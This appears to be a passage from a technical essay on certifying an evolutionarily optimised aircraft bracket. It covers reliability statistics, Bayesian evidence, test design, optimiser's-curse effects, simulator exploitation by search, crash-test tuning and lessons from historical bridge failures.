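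Some engineers had concluded from the argument that failure probabilities for design faults are a waste of effort. Others had used it to defend the existing aircraft software guideline, which calls for careful development practices but no demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both positions because choosing between sets of good practices still requires judging which makes accidents rarer. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, strongly for the most critical software, but includes the caveat that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

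Reliability targets have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, and that the limit for a later British design was once in a billion. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the stricter target takes 3 billion trials without a failure, up from 30 million.

Unlike software, metal brackets age, but the 3.0/λ formula gives an hour on a new bracket the same weight as an hour on an old one. With unlimited money, a company could run 350,000 brackets for a year without failure and collect just over 3 billion hours. If corrosion takes eight years to get through the wall, all 350,000 could still fail in the eighth year.

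### What family history adds

The calculations for F so far ignore earlier experience with brackets. Bayesian statistics can take it into account. The engineer starts with a prior, a distribution that gives the plausibility of each possible failure probability, and updates it after each test.

Beta(1, *b*) priors are convenient when every test is clean. The confidence that the failure probability is below 1% is then 1 − 0.99^*b*, and each clean trial adds 1 to *b*. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1). It starts with 1% confidence and needs 298 clean trials to reach 95%. A Beta(1, 299) prior starts at 95%. A company that adopts the second prior for F is claiming that its older brackets provide as much evidence as 298 clean tests of the new one.

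That may be fair for a bracket that differs from its predecessors by a few grams. For F, the company might say there is an 80% chance that it belongs with the older brackets and a 20% chance that it doesn't. The number of tests it needs then depends heavily on what it believes about the second case:

| If F doesn't belong with the older brackets | Clean trials for 95% confidence in 99% reliability |
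|---|---|
| Any failure probability is equally plausible | 21 |
| The failure probability is just above 1% | 222 |

In the first row, an F that is too unreliable is probably so bad that a few tests would expose it. In the second row, it is only slightly too unreliable and passes nearly every test. The company has no data to choose between the rows, and the choice changes the number of brackets tenfold.

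Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by having the assessor state only the beliefs that evidence supports, then finding the worst prior that fits them. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) give an example about self-driving cars in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. Before any road tests, the assessor is 90% sure that the chance of a fatal accident per mile is at most one in 10 billion. The assessor wants 95% confidence that it is at most one in 100 million. In the worst case, this takes 75.5 million miles without a fatal accident. That is about a quarter of the 300 million that the zero-failure formula requires, but the assessor still has to justify the initial 90% confidence.

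Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. An applicant therefore can't establish one cautious prior and use it for every claim. Suppose an assessor has a small doubt about a design that has passed 100 tests. For the claim that it will pass the next one, the most conservative prior puts that doubt at a failure probability of about 1%, because a much worse design would probably have failed already and a much better one would probably pass. For the claim that the failure probability is below one in 1,000, the most conservative prior puts the doubt just above one in 1,000.

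### When a new design may borrow a record

Littlewood and Strigini describe two sources of error in borrowing evidence from earlier products. The earlier record may be a small sample, and the new product may not belong to the same population. The first error is easy to calculate. If a design method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who started with a uniform prior should give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. The second is harder because they know of no convincing measure of how similar two software products are. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) also warns that small changes in the architecture or functions of an automated driving system can make knowledge from earlier systems unrepresentative.

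Past tests are somewhat more useful for structures, because engineers can compare load paths, materials and stresses, and section 25.307 already requires more testing for parts that are less similar to tested ones. But an evolutionary search can raise its score by moving away from older designs, and the changes that raise the score may also make the old test record irrelevant.

Borrowing from an old system's record is easier to justify when there are grounds to think the new system is at least as good. The grounds Salako and colleagues list include fixing known defects, adding an independent safety monitor, and having collected the old record in harsher conditions. Under IEC 61508, a record counts only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions, a restriction Salako and colleagues consider wasteful.

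In their calculations for the driving example, a longer clean record in one city at first reduces the number of clean miles the car needs in the next, but beyond a certain length it increases that number without limit. When the first record is almost perfect, the claim that the car does no worse in the second city becomes very demanding, and the stated beliefs don't rule out a car that is superb in one city and poor in the other. An earlier design's excellent record can therefore be of little help in certifying a new one unless the assessor also has evidence linking the performance of the two designs.

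The argument wouldn't apply to bracket F anyway, because there is no reason to expect it to be at least as strong as the present bracket. Its wall is thinner and its peak stress is 38% higher. A heavier bracket with a thicker wall might qualify, but a search for low weight won't produce one.

Clean tests can also be weaker evidence than they look if their results are correlated. If all 299 brackets came from one batch of aluminium, the tests mostly show that the batch was good. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that treating tests as independent can make an assessment very optimistic. In its worst-case analysis, confidence rises with the number of clean tests, peaks, and then falls towards zero. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), explains that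 a long run of successes could mean that the system is excellent, or that each success makes the next one more likely. A cautious assessor with weak prior evidence has to allow for the second possibility. The company can reduce the correlation by testing brackets from different batches, machines and shifts.

A small doubt about an analysis can outweigh the very low risk it calculates. In an example from Strigini (2025), an analysis puts the chance of a mishap at one in 10 million. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100, the overall chance is about one in 1,000. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly such advance assessments can fail. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini,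 2022) proposes putting a new type of system into service gradually, with each stage of safe operation justifying the next. For F, this could mean starting with a few aircraft and inspecting them often, which would also give its wall its first real exposure to damp air.

### What standards charge for a missing test

Some standards require a stronger design when evidence is missing. Under the general standard for verifying spacecraft hardware at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, a metal structure needs a factor of safety of 1.4 against breaking if engineers will test its strength, and 2.6 if they rely on analysis alone. For a limit load of 10 kN, the calculated strength must be 14 kN with a test and 26 kN without one. Bracket F carries 15 kN with almost nothing to spare, so it could use only the test option. If strength rose in proportion to weight, an untested bracket would weigh 86% more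 than a tested one, which would more than cancel F's 26% weight saving.

A higher factor can only partly replace a test, because it covers errors only up to a certain size. Some of the early thin cylinders buckled at 10% of their calculated load, and a factor of 2.6 would not have prevented this. Factors like this work best for familiar shapes, where calculations are seldom far wrong.

The European space standards body (ECSS, 2019) defines separate factors for some of these doubts. The model factor depends on how well the mathematical model represents the structure, and the project factor allows for an immature design. An unusual evolved part might need a higher model factor even if its design is final.

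For buildings, the Eurocodes (the European standards for structural design) include an annex on design assisted by testing. Engineers break several specimens, take the average, and reduce it to a strength that 95% of specimens should exceed. The reduction depends on the number of tests and on whether the scatter was already known from comparable parts. The table shows the result for steel roof brackets that break at an average of 100 kN, with a standard deviation of 10 kN.

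| Specimens | Strength if the scatter was already known (kN) | Strength if the scatter comes only from these tests (kN) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 | 82 | 77 |
| 10 | 83 | 81 |
| 30 | 83 | 83 |

With three specimens, an unfamiliar bracket is rated 15 kN lower than a familiar one that performed identically. Seven more tests remove nearly all of that difference. This is a clear and reasonable penalty for novelty, but it covers only uncertainty about scatter in the measured property, so none of these ratings would reflect corrosion.

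### Proof loads

In a proof test, the manufacturer loads the part that will go into service. NASA requires the load to exceed the limit load without permanently deforming the part. It uses proof tests on every unit whose strength depends on workmanship. The test supports the first of the four claims for each bracket separately, so the manufacturer doesn't need to know how strength varies from one bracket to the next.

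A proof test can also put an upper limit on the size of hidden cracks. In a brittle part, the critical crack length, at which the part breaks, is inversely proportional to the square of the stress. If a bracket survives 12 kN, any crack in it must be shorter than the critical length at that load. At the limit load of 10 kN, the critical length is 1.2² = 1.44 times as long, so a crack would have to grow by at least 44% before the limit load could break the bracket. Engineers can calculate how many flights that growth would take and schedule inspections accordingly.

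A proof test result applies to the bracket as it was on the day of the test, with the load in the direction the rig applied. It doesn't account for later corrosion. A proof load that is too high can also start the damage the test was meant to detect.

### Fatigue tests

Repeated loads can crack a part that would survive any one of them. Because fatigue lives vary widely, engineers test for several times the intended life, a multiple called the scatter factor. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of bracket life has a standard deviation of 0.15. One specimen then has to last 10^(0.15 × 3.97), or about 3.9 times the service life, to show with 95% confidence that 99% of brackets will reach that service life. For 60,000 flights with one load cycle each, that is about 236,000 cycles. If the new shape or process raises the standard deviation to 0.25, the factor becomes 9.8, and the specimen has to last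 about 590,000 cycles.

At one cycle a second, the rig finishes 236,000 cycles in under three days, and hardly anything corrodes in that time. In service, a corrosion pit can start a fatigue crack, which then exposes fresh metal to the damp. A bracket that passed separate fatigue and salt-spray tests could still fail when both kinds of damage happen together.

An earlier test can also make a later one misleading. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in 1954 after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, although a test fuselage had lasted more than 15,000 cycles. Engineers had earlier loaded the same fuselage to twice its operating pressure. This stretched the metal at the most highly stressed corners and left it in compression, which slowed the growth of cracks. The aircraft in service had not been loaded this way, so the test fuselage no longer represented them.

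### Tests beyond service levels

Engineers set qualification tests above service levels partly to save time and partly to allow for unexpected conditions. If a bracket survives twice the expected vibration, a modest error in the forecast shouldn't matter. Littlewood and Strigini accept this argument for conventional engineering if behaviour changes smoothly with stress and engineers know which stresses matter. They think software usually meets neither condition. An evolved circuit that depends on stray charge probably doesn't meet them either.

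For metal parts, it is hard to know which stress to raise. Extra vibration won't reveal a corrosion problem, and extra heat may hide one by drying out the specimen. A search program can also change the way a design is most likely to fail, so the overload that exposed problems in the old bracket may not reveal the new one's weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini note a similar effect when people improve designs by hand, since strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that wasn't designed to carry it.

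Maintenance errors and unforeseen loads are harder still, because they aren't on the test plan. A mechanic may overtighten a bolt, leave out a washer, or use the bracket as a step. The company can test for the errors it thinks of, and 3.0 mm of aluminium will probably withstand more of the others than 1.8 mm.

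## Designs tuned to the tests that judge them

The formula for clean trials assumes that the results played no part in choosing the design. That can be true of bracket F's load tests, but not of its simulated peak stress of 248 MPa, because the search kept F partly for that result. When a program keeps the design with the best of many imperfect scores, that score usually makes the design look better than it is.

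### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a program scores 10,000 equally good designs, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. The program picks the design with the highest score, which is the one with the largest positive error. The largest of 10,000 such errors averages 3.85 standard deviations, so the winner looks about 19% better than it is.

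| Equally good designs compared | Apparent advantage of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value, without adjusting the estimates, should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Real candidates differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. Let true quality also vary with a standard deviation of 5%. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1%, and the best of 10,000 looks 27% better than average. The share of that lead that should survive is

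σ(quality)² / [σ(quality)² + σ(error)²],

which here is 25/50, or one half. The winner is really about 14% better than average, and the other half of its apparent gain is luck. The search was still worthwhile, because 14% is a large improvement, but anyone who relied on the full 27% would be badly wrong.

If the error were half as large, four fifths of the gain would remain. The disappointment also shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their paper.

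Statisticians correct for the optimizer's curse with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how much the true scores vary and how much the errors vary, then pulls each score towards the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a similar paper a year later. To apply it to a bracket, engineers would need to know how large the simulation's errors are for shapes like the winner, and they may have little data on such shapes.

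The same effect applies to pass marks. Suppose ten light brackets all have a true peak stress of 255 MPa, over the 250 MPa limit, and the simulation's error has a standard deviation of 5 MPa. Each bracket has a 16% chance of appearing to pass. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will appear to pass, and the search will keep that one. F's margin of 2 MPa is small compared with this error.

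Running the same simulation of F again wouldn't help. The company would get 248 MPa again, because the error varies between designs but not between runs.

### When the search finds the simulator's mistakes

Random error is enough to cause the optimiser's curse. A simulator that is consistently wrong about some kind of design causes a worse problem, because the search can move towards those designs step by step.

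Suppose the bracket simulation divides the metal into cells 1 mm wide and can't resolve an inside corner with a radius smaller than that. A sharper corner uses slightly less metal but concentrates the stress. Below 1 mm, the true stress keeps rising but the calculated stress doesn't, so the search can sharpen the corner to save weight without the simulation showing any added stress. It will do so as far as its settings allow, and the finished bracket may crack there.

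An engineer who knows the spread of random errors can estimate how much to subtract from the winning design's score. A consistent error can inflate that score by as much as the worst error anywhere in the range the search can reach.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* contains 32 anecdotes about evolutionary search, many of them about exploits like this. Two are close to engineering. In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but it almost immediately produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The evolved software was applying a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as a four-digit counter goes from 9999 to 0000. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded no force on the aircraft or the pilot and awarded a perfect score.

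In the other case, an evolved lens system performed twice as well as two families of designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The optical calculation may have been correct, but the specification set no limit on thickness, so this mistake is more like the missing wall-thickness term in the search for bracket F than like Feldt's overflow.

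These stories prove that exploitation happens, but they can't show how often. The organisers asked researchers for anecdotes through the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and selected a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the searches that went well. The organisers suggest a survey to measure how often researchers experience such surprises.

The collection probably also favours mistakes that were easy to notice. Feldt became suspicious because his results were far too good. If a flaw in a simulator made a bracket look 5% stronger, the engineers might accept the result without noticing the flaw, and would then have nothing to submit.

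### Measuring the gap

Engineers often replace a slow physics simulation with a surrogate, a fast approximation trained on the slow simulation's results. They can then run the slow simulation on the winning design to measure the surrogate's error. Several research groups reported such comparisons in 2026.

*ShapeBench* (2026), a set of standard problems in aerodynamic design, includes NeuralFoil, a surrogate for wing sections that imitates a slower program, XFOIL. NeuralFoil's average drag error relative to XFOIL is as low as 0.37% in smooth flow and 2.0% after a stall. But when an optimiser used NeuralFoil to maximise the ratio of lift to drag, the two programs differed by about 9% on the best design and by up to 18% on some others explored in the search.

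The comparison is slightly unfair to the surrogate, because small errors in lift and drag can add up when one is divided by the other. Even so, the winner's error was far larger than the 1% or 2% an engineer might have expected. In another *ShapeBench* problem, a search for a low-drag car shape found one with an excellent score but little physical credibility, and the diagnostics suggested that the search had exploited the surrogate.

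*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) optimised power modules, the packaged switches that control large electric currents. The surrogate model's largest errors in predicting ceramic stress were at the edges of the permitted design range, where the optimisers found their best designs. In the first round, the model underestimated the stress by about a quarter for the designs with the lowest predicted stress.

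A surrogate can pass an ordinary accuracy check and still mislead an optimiser. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on tiny inductors for radio chips, describes an "optimization illusion" in which the surrogate accurately predicts examples withheld from its training, but the optimiser finds a design that meets the target only in the surrogate's predictions and misses it in electromagnetic simulation. The withheld examples come from the same range as the training data, while the optimiser can search outside that range.

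Two other papers suggest that surrogates are more reliable when the search stays near the designs they were trained on. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) compared searches that used a surrogate with searches that ran the accurate simulation on every candidate. For components that block a band of frequencies, relying on the surrogate alone gave significantly worse results. The researchers suggest that components that let a band through fared better because the training data contained more such designs.

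The other paper, *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026), found that its surrogate mostly led to the same results as the full physics model. Three cases differed more, mainly because the search went near or beyond the edge of the training data, but even their solutions stayed close to the best region. So a search doesn't inevitably exploit a surrogate's errors, and a surrogate can be a good way to find a starting point for more careful analysis.

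All these comparisons measure one program against another, so they don't show how accurately the slower simulation predicts the behavior of a physical part. A search that used the slower simulation directly could exploit its errors in the same way.

### Crash tests on the other side of the car

In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which a car hits a barrier with only its front left corner. According to The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016), IIHS chose the driver's side because a car on the road always has a driver but not always a front passenger. Thirteen carmakers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three quarters of the redesigned vehicles earned a good rating.

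IIHS later ran the same test at 40 miles per hour on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating, while the other six ranged from acceptable to poor. IIHS noted that more than 1,600 front-seat passengers had died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

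Some of the drop could be the optimiser's curse. IIHS picked vehicles that had the top rating, and because crashes vary, a few might have scored lower on a second test of the same side. But an earlier comparison points to the cars' design. *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* describes IIHS's passenger-side tests of two cars that had scored well on the driver's side. One had similar structures on both sides and passed. The other had obvious structural upgrades only on the driver's side and did worse on the passenger's side. The article also quotes a carmaker's reply that some differences between left and right are unavoidable and that its designs are meant to perform equally well in real crashes.

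In 2017, IIHS made the passenger-side test part of its regular programme. It kept the speed, added a second dummy in the passenger seat, and required 2018 models to earn a good or acceptable result to win its top award. Ten midsize cars earned good ratings in the first round, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) adds that none of the midsize cars had a poor or marginal structure, and that the most urgent remaining need was better airbags and belts to protect passengers' heads. These cars were not the seven SUVs tested earlier, so the results don't measure how much any one model improved.

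Designing for the test saved lives. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, a later IIHS study of real crashes, found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. But cars often improved only on the side that IIHS tested.

Something similar happened with side impacts. When IIHS introduced a tougher side test, it tested 20 small SUVs that all had good ratings in the original. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports a wide range of results, so the old test could no longer distinguish between vehicles that performed quite differently in a harder crash.

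Human teams designed these cars, so the case is evidence about tuning to tests in general, not about evolutionary search. A search program could do the same much faster because it can try thousands of designs against one test, and it lacks an engineer's understanding that the passenger matters too.

### A maturity scale for simulations

The FAA already accepts some structural calculations when tests support them. In March 2026, a steering group led by Ed Glaessgen of NASA and Michael Gorelik of the FAA published the *Computational Materials for Qualification and Certification (CM4QC) Strategy Document*, a plan to go further by using simulation to help certify printed metal parts. The plan draws on more than five years of work by specialists from government, universities and companies such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but it is not federal policy.

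The group focuses on models of the metal itself. A printer melts powder layer by layer, and each spot in the part heats and cools differently, so strength can vary within a part as well as between parts. The models predict those differences from the printing conditions. Manufacturers already use the models in early development, but regulators don't yet trust them enough for certification. According to the document, the FAA's rules on airframe materials and manufacturing allow only test data, whereas its fatigue rules also allow analysis supported by test evidence.

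Glaessgen and colleagues don't want to replace testing. They want models to show where a part is most likely to be weak, so that engineers can test those places first. To judge whether a model is good enough, they propose five maturity levels:

| Level | State of the simulation | What engineers can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models defined, accuracy largely unproven | Physical insight, but not certification work |
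| 2 | Can compare or rank designs, validation incomplete | Informing other work relevant to certification |
| 3 | Verified and validated for limited cases | Mainly research |
| 4 | Fully verified and validated for industrial uses | Guiding design and development, occasionally certification |
| 5 | In wide use across industry | Certification, directly |

Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with experiments. An assessor rates the simulation on eight criteria, including validation, uncertainty, supporting data and the range of conditions in which it applies. The lowest rating sets the overall level. The level applies to a particular use, so the same software could be at level 4 for one part and level 2 for another.

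Suppose bracket F is printed, and the company's simulation reaches level 4 on seven criteria but only level 2 on validation because nobody has tested printed walls that thin. The simulation is then at level 2 overall. It can rank brackets, as a search program requires, but the company couldn't rely on it to certify the winner.

The group has started implementation, according to NIST's *CM4QC Phase II*. Glaessgen and colleagues recommend that regulators and industry agree on how much validation a model needs, based on how serious a failure would be and how heavily certification relies on the model.

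### Can the search's own model serve as evidence?

Under the document's rules, engineers must not validate a model with the data they used to calibrate it. Calibration adjusts the model until it matches the data, so a good match afterwards proves little. A search adjusts the design until it performs well in the model, so a good result from the same model likewise proves little about the design. The floating wind foundation's score of 91 has this weakness too, since the search could stop only when the score was high enough. An assessor should ask whether a search used the simulation to choose the part, although none of the eight criteria specifically covers this.

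A simulation that is accurate on existing parts can still be wrong about F. Suppose the company checks its simulation against 50 ordinary brackets and finds an average error of 2%. An engineer can expect a similar error on another ordinary bracket, but not necessarily on F, which the search may have selected because the simulation underestimates its stress.

A firm upper limit on the error would be much better evidence than an average. If the company could show that the true stress never exceeds the calculated stress by more than 5% for any bracket the search could have produced, then the search could not have found a bracket with a larger error. F would fail because its true stress might be as high as 260 MPa, while the present bracket would pass because its true stress could not exceed 189 MPa. The company could also rerun the search with calculated stress limited to 238 MPa, and any bracket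 that met this limit would have a true stress of no more than 250 MPa.

Such a limit is hard to establish for shapes that nobody has built. The company could narrow the search to dimensions covered by its tests, which might exclude the lightest designs. The maturity scale encourages this approach, because from level 3 the software must control or warn about use outside the approved range. Such a warning would catch many of the designs at the edges where the surrogates for power modules and inductors went wrong, but not an error in the middle of the range.

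So the model that selected F can't provide independent evidence that F is strong enough. It can still help the company decide where to place strain gauges and predict what they will read.

### A second model

The easiest independent check is to analyse the winner with a different simulation. If the second model's errors are unrelated to the first's, its estimate will be right on average and will show that the 19% lead in the example of 10,000 equally good designs is false. But models often share errors. If their errors are the same size and have a correlation of 0.5, the second model will still overstate the winner's performance by about 10% on average.

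Two stress-analysis programs that use the same material data, for example, will both be wrong if the data are wrong, and neither will predict corrosion if both leave it out. Even a much slower model may be inaccurate. The reference model in the power-module study differed from measured warping by 15% to 34%, and the researchers emphasise that they haven't validated their optimised designs on hardware.

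The company should settle on one design before it runs the second model, and report the result even if it is bad. If it instead sends 100 finalists to the second model and keeps the one with the best result, that result also suffers from the optimiser's curse. With equally good finalists and a 5% error, it would overstate the winner by 13%.

A company could also compare a simulator that takes little compute with a reference model before the search begins. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) proposes a measure of how far such a simulator falls short of the reference and applies it to genetic circuits. This could stop a company from starting with a poor simulator, but the results hold only for the models and range of designs it examined.

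### Withheld load cases

Another remedy is to test designs under loads that were kept out of the search. Suppose the pump can pull its bracket in any direction between straight down and straight sideways, but the search program scores each candidate only at 0°, 45° and 90°. It might produce a bracket with struts along those three directions and very little strength between them, much as the laminate with all its fibres at 0° was weak sideways. Engineers can check for this by also calculating the stress at 20° and 70°, which were not used in the search.

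This is close to what IIHS did when it tested the passenger's side. Withholding loads works best when they are variations on those used in the search. Withholding a different kind of load, such as the shock of a hard landing, would be a poor idea, because the search would not favor designs that could withstand it and the bracket would probably fail.

Withheld loads provide weaker evidence each time the company reuses them. If an inadequate bracket has a 10% chance of passing them by luck, a company that tries ten such brackets has a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass. The engineers might also respond to a failure by adding a strut at 20°, which improves the bracket at that angle but may leave it inadequate at 30°. An authority that accepts this kind of evidence should therefore ask how many designs the company tested against the withheld loads.

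The company can't easily withhold a load from itself either, since the engineers who set up the search usually know all the loads. Someone outside the team could choose the angles and keep them in a sealed file until the design is final. But if the same simulation calculates the stress at all five angles, its errors will affect the withheld cases too.

### Physical tests after the design is frozen

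A physical test avoids the simulator's errors, as long as its results don't feed back into the search. If they do, the search can tune the design to the test, as it did when the evolved tone detector came to depend on the quirks of one chip.

The company should therefore freeze the drawings of bracket F and then let someone else choose at least some of the tests. That person can target the places in the finished shape where the simulation is least trustworthy, such as the thinnest part of the wall, a very sharp corner, or any dimension at the limit of its permitted range. Testing a few load directions chosen at random would help find weaknesses the tester didn't suspect.

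Strain gauges would reveal any mismatch with the simulation. The FAA expects the company to investigate a mismatch even if F holds the load. Glaessgen and colleagues recommend that modellers and experimenters plan validation tests together, so that the laboratory measures everything needed for the model, such as how the bolts hold the part. For F, the two groups could plan together without letting the modellers choose all the loads.

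A late test is expensive if it finds a fault. If the frozen bracket fails at 20°, the company has to change it, and a second test at 20° will show only that the repair worked. To get independent evidence about the new bracket, the tester has to choose new loads, and the company has to pay for new specimens and another few weeks in the laboratory.

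## Where rules stop applying, and what could replace them

The company can use tests and simulations to find out how strong bracket F is, but not whether obeying the 2.0 mm clause still makes a bracket safer. Bridge engineers have long faced the same problem, and several famous bridges fell even though their designers had used the accepted methods of the day.

### Bridges that outgrew their rules

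In 1977, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. In *The 30-year failure cycle*, the forensic engineer Sean Brady writes that they identified a series of bridges of well-established types. In the early bridges of each type, some effect was too small to matter, but engineers then built larger or lighter versions until that effect caused one to collapse.

| Bridge | Year | Type | Effect that became decisive |
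|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, Britain | 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Sideways buckling of the girders |
| Tay, Britain | 1879 | Truss | Wind load |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | Buckling of members in compression |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension | Oscillation in the wind |
| Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Flaws and welding stresses in thin plates |

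In the 1850s, designers such as John Roebling fitted suspension bridges with stiffening trusses and extra ties because wind had wrecked earlier ones. The stiffening worked so well that by the 1900s designers barely thought about oscillation, and they gradually left the stiffening out. The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. It collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour, and the investigators found that its design had followed accepted practice. Bracket F could fail for a similar reason if the 2.0 mm clause has prevented some kind of failure so effectively that engineers have forgotten about it.

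A good record also influenced the approval of the Dee Bridge. According to a historian quoted by the engineer Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004), the government inspector disliked this type of girder but virtually admitted that he had approved the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to be working.

### What the bridge record can't prove

Sibly set out to study failures caused by extending existing methods, so his examples naturally fit that description. Nobody counted the extended designs that stayed up. His examples therefore show that following accepted methods can lead to disaster, but not how often it does.

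Some of the examples also have other explanations. The Tay Bridge's spans were no longer than ones engineers had already built, and a later study of photographs of the wreckage suggests that loose joints failed through metal fatigue. At Quebec, the chief consultant never visited the site. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, ranked a set of accidents by how inevitable they were and found that human error was the main cause.

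Sometimes the rule would have worked if engineers had followed it. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007 under heavy loading. According to Engineers Ireland's *The Minneapolis I-35W bridge collapse*, the bridge would probably have survived if the plates joining its members had met the relevant standard.

Sibly and Walker noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart, though they offered this only as a point for discussion. In the 1990s, Petroski speculated that another major failure might come around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. No such failure occurred, but he then argued that two new footbridges in Paris and London fitted the pattern because they had swayed badly enough to close. Neither fell, so counting them widens the definition of failure after the prediction was made, which makes the prediction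 much easier to fulfil.

### New rules for box girders

A steel box girder is a hollow beam made of thin, stiffened plates. Five box-girder bridges failed between 1969 and 1973, killing 56 people, according to Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse*. The Milford Haven collapse began in a diaphragm, a plate inside the box. Designers didn't yet understand how diaphragms behaved, and the codes reflected that. Dowling (1975), in *Strength of Steel Box-Girder Bridges*, explains that many procedures for plate girders didn't directly apply to box girders, which use thin stiffened plate more widely.

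At West Gate, poor decisions on site also contributed. Two halves of a span didn't line up, so the builders put concrete blocks on one of them to close a 115 mm gap, and the top plate buckled. Workers then removed bolts to flatten the buckle. After they had taken out 37, the span fell and killed 35 people.

The British government appointed a committee under Alec Merrison to examine the design rules. After seeing the committee's interim rules in July 1971, the government partly closed 42 bridges and delayed 61 others, according to Hansard (1971), the record of Parliament. By March 1972, engineers had finished checking 35 of the restricted bridges (Hansard, 1972). Twenty met the new rules as built, and the other 15 needed strengthening.

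This is better evidence than a list of collapses, because it includes bridges that were still standing. It suggests that the old methods had left many box girders with less margin than their designers believed. But a bridge could fail the new rules without being close to collapse. The minister described the risk as very slight, and according to another Hansard entry from that month, newspapers had questioned whether the Merrison rules were valid.

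Merrison warned that codes could never guarantee against "stupidity, carelessness or incompetence", and his committee recommended procedures as well as rules. Firth's *Learning from history* lists the four procedures, including independent checks of both the design and the method of construction.

Engineers still build box girders, but they may also be forgetting the reasons for the rules introduced after the 1970 collapses. *Merrison Revolutionised Design after 1970 UK Box Girder Collapses* (2018) argues that later codes oversimplified the Merrison committee's work and urges engineers to return to the original research.

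### When a rule stops being evidence

Following an engineering rule is evidence of safety only if the reason that parts following it tend to be safe still applies. This condition can fail in three ways.

*The design lies outside the data.* Suppose engineers learned from brackets with ribs up to 12 mm high that 2.0 mm walls were safe. F has a 20 mm rib, so their experience would be a poor guide to F even if its wall were 2.0 mm thick.

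The hazard behind a rule may be absent from a new design or more serious in it. A rule meant to prevent tearing during milling has no purpose for a printed bracket. But corrosion could be worse in a new shape. If it takes ten years to get through a wall exposed on one side, it would take five to get through an equally thick strut exposed on both.

*The design obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose.* Suppose the clause guards against buckling, and the engineers add it to the search as a minimum wall thickness. The fitness function counts mass and peak stress but not buckling, so the search could save weight by moving the wall's supports from 50 mm to 70 mm apart while keeping the wall at 2.0 mm. The new bracket obeys the clause, but its wall buckles at (50/70)², or 51%, of the original wall's buckling stress. A 1.8 mm wall with supports 45 mm apart breaks the clause but buckles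 at the same stress as the original.

So compliance can also be unreliable evidence that a design is sound. When brackets were drawn by hand, an inspector who measured the wall could reasonably assume that an engineer had spaced the supports sensibly, so the clause didn't have to mention spacing. A search program doesn't have an engineer's habits. Rushby points out that the same problem can occur without search: when the argument behind a standard is unstated, a system can meet the standard and be certified without enough scrutiny.

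Certifiers could respond to this problem in at least five ways.

### Keep the rules inside the search

The easiest response is to make every rule a constraint, so that the program rejects any candidate that breaks one. The company then doesn't need a finding of legal equivalence. Standards contain accumulated experience, and Rushby describes them as a "solid 'floor'" for safety. A constraint can protect against a hazard even if nobody remembers it. For the pump bracket, this approach adds only 28 g.

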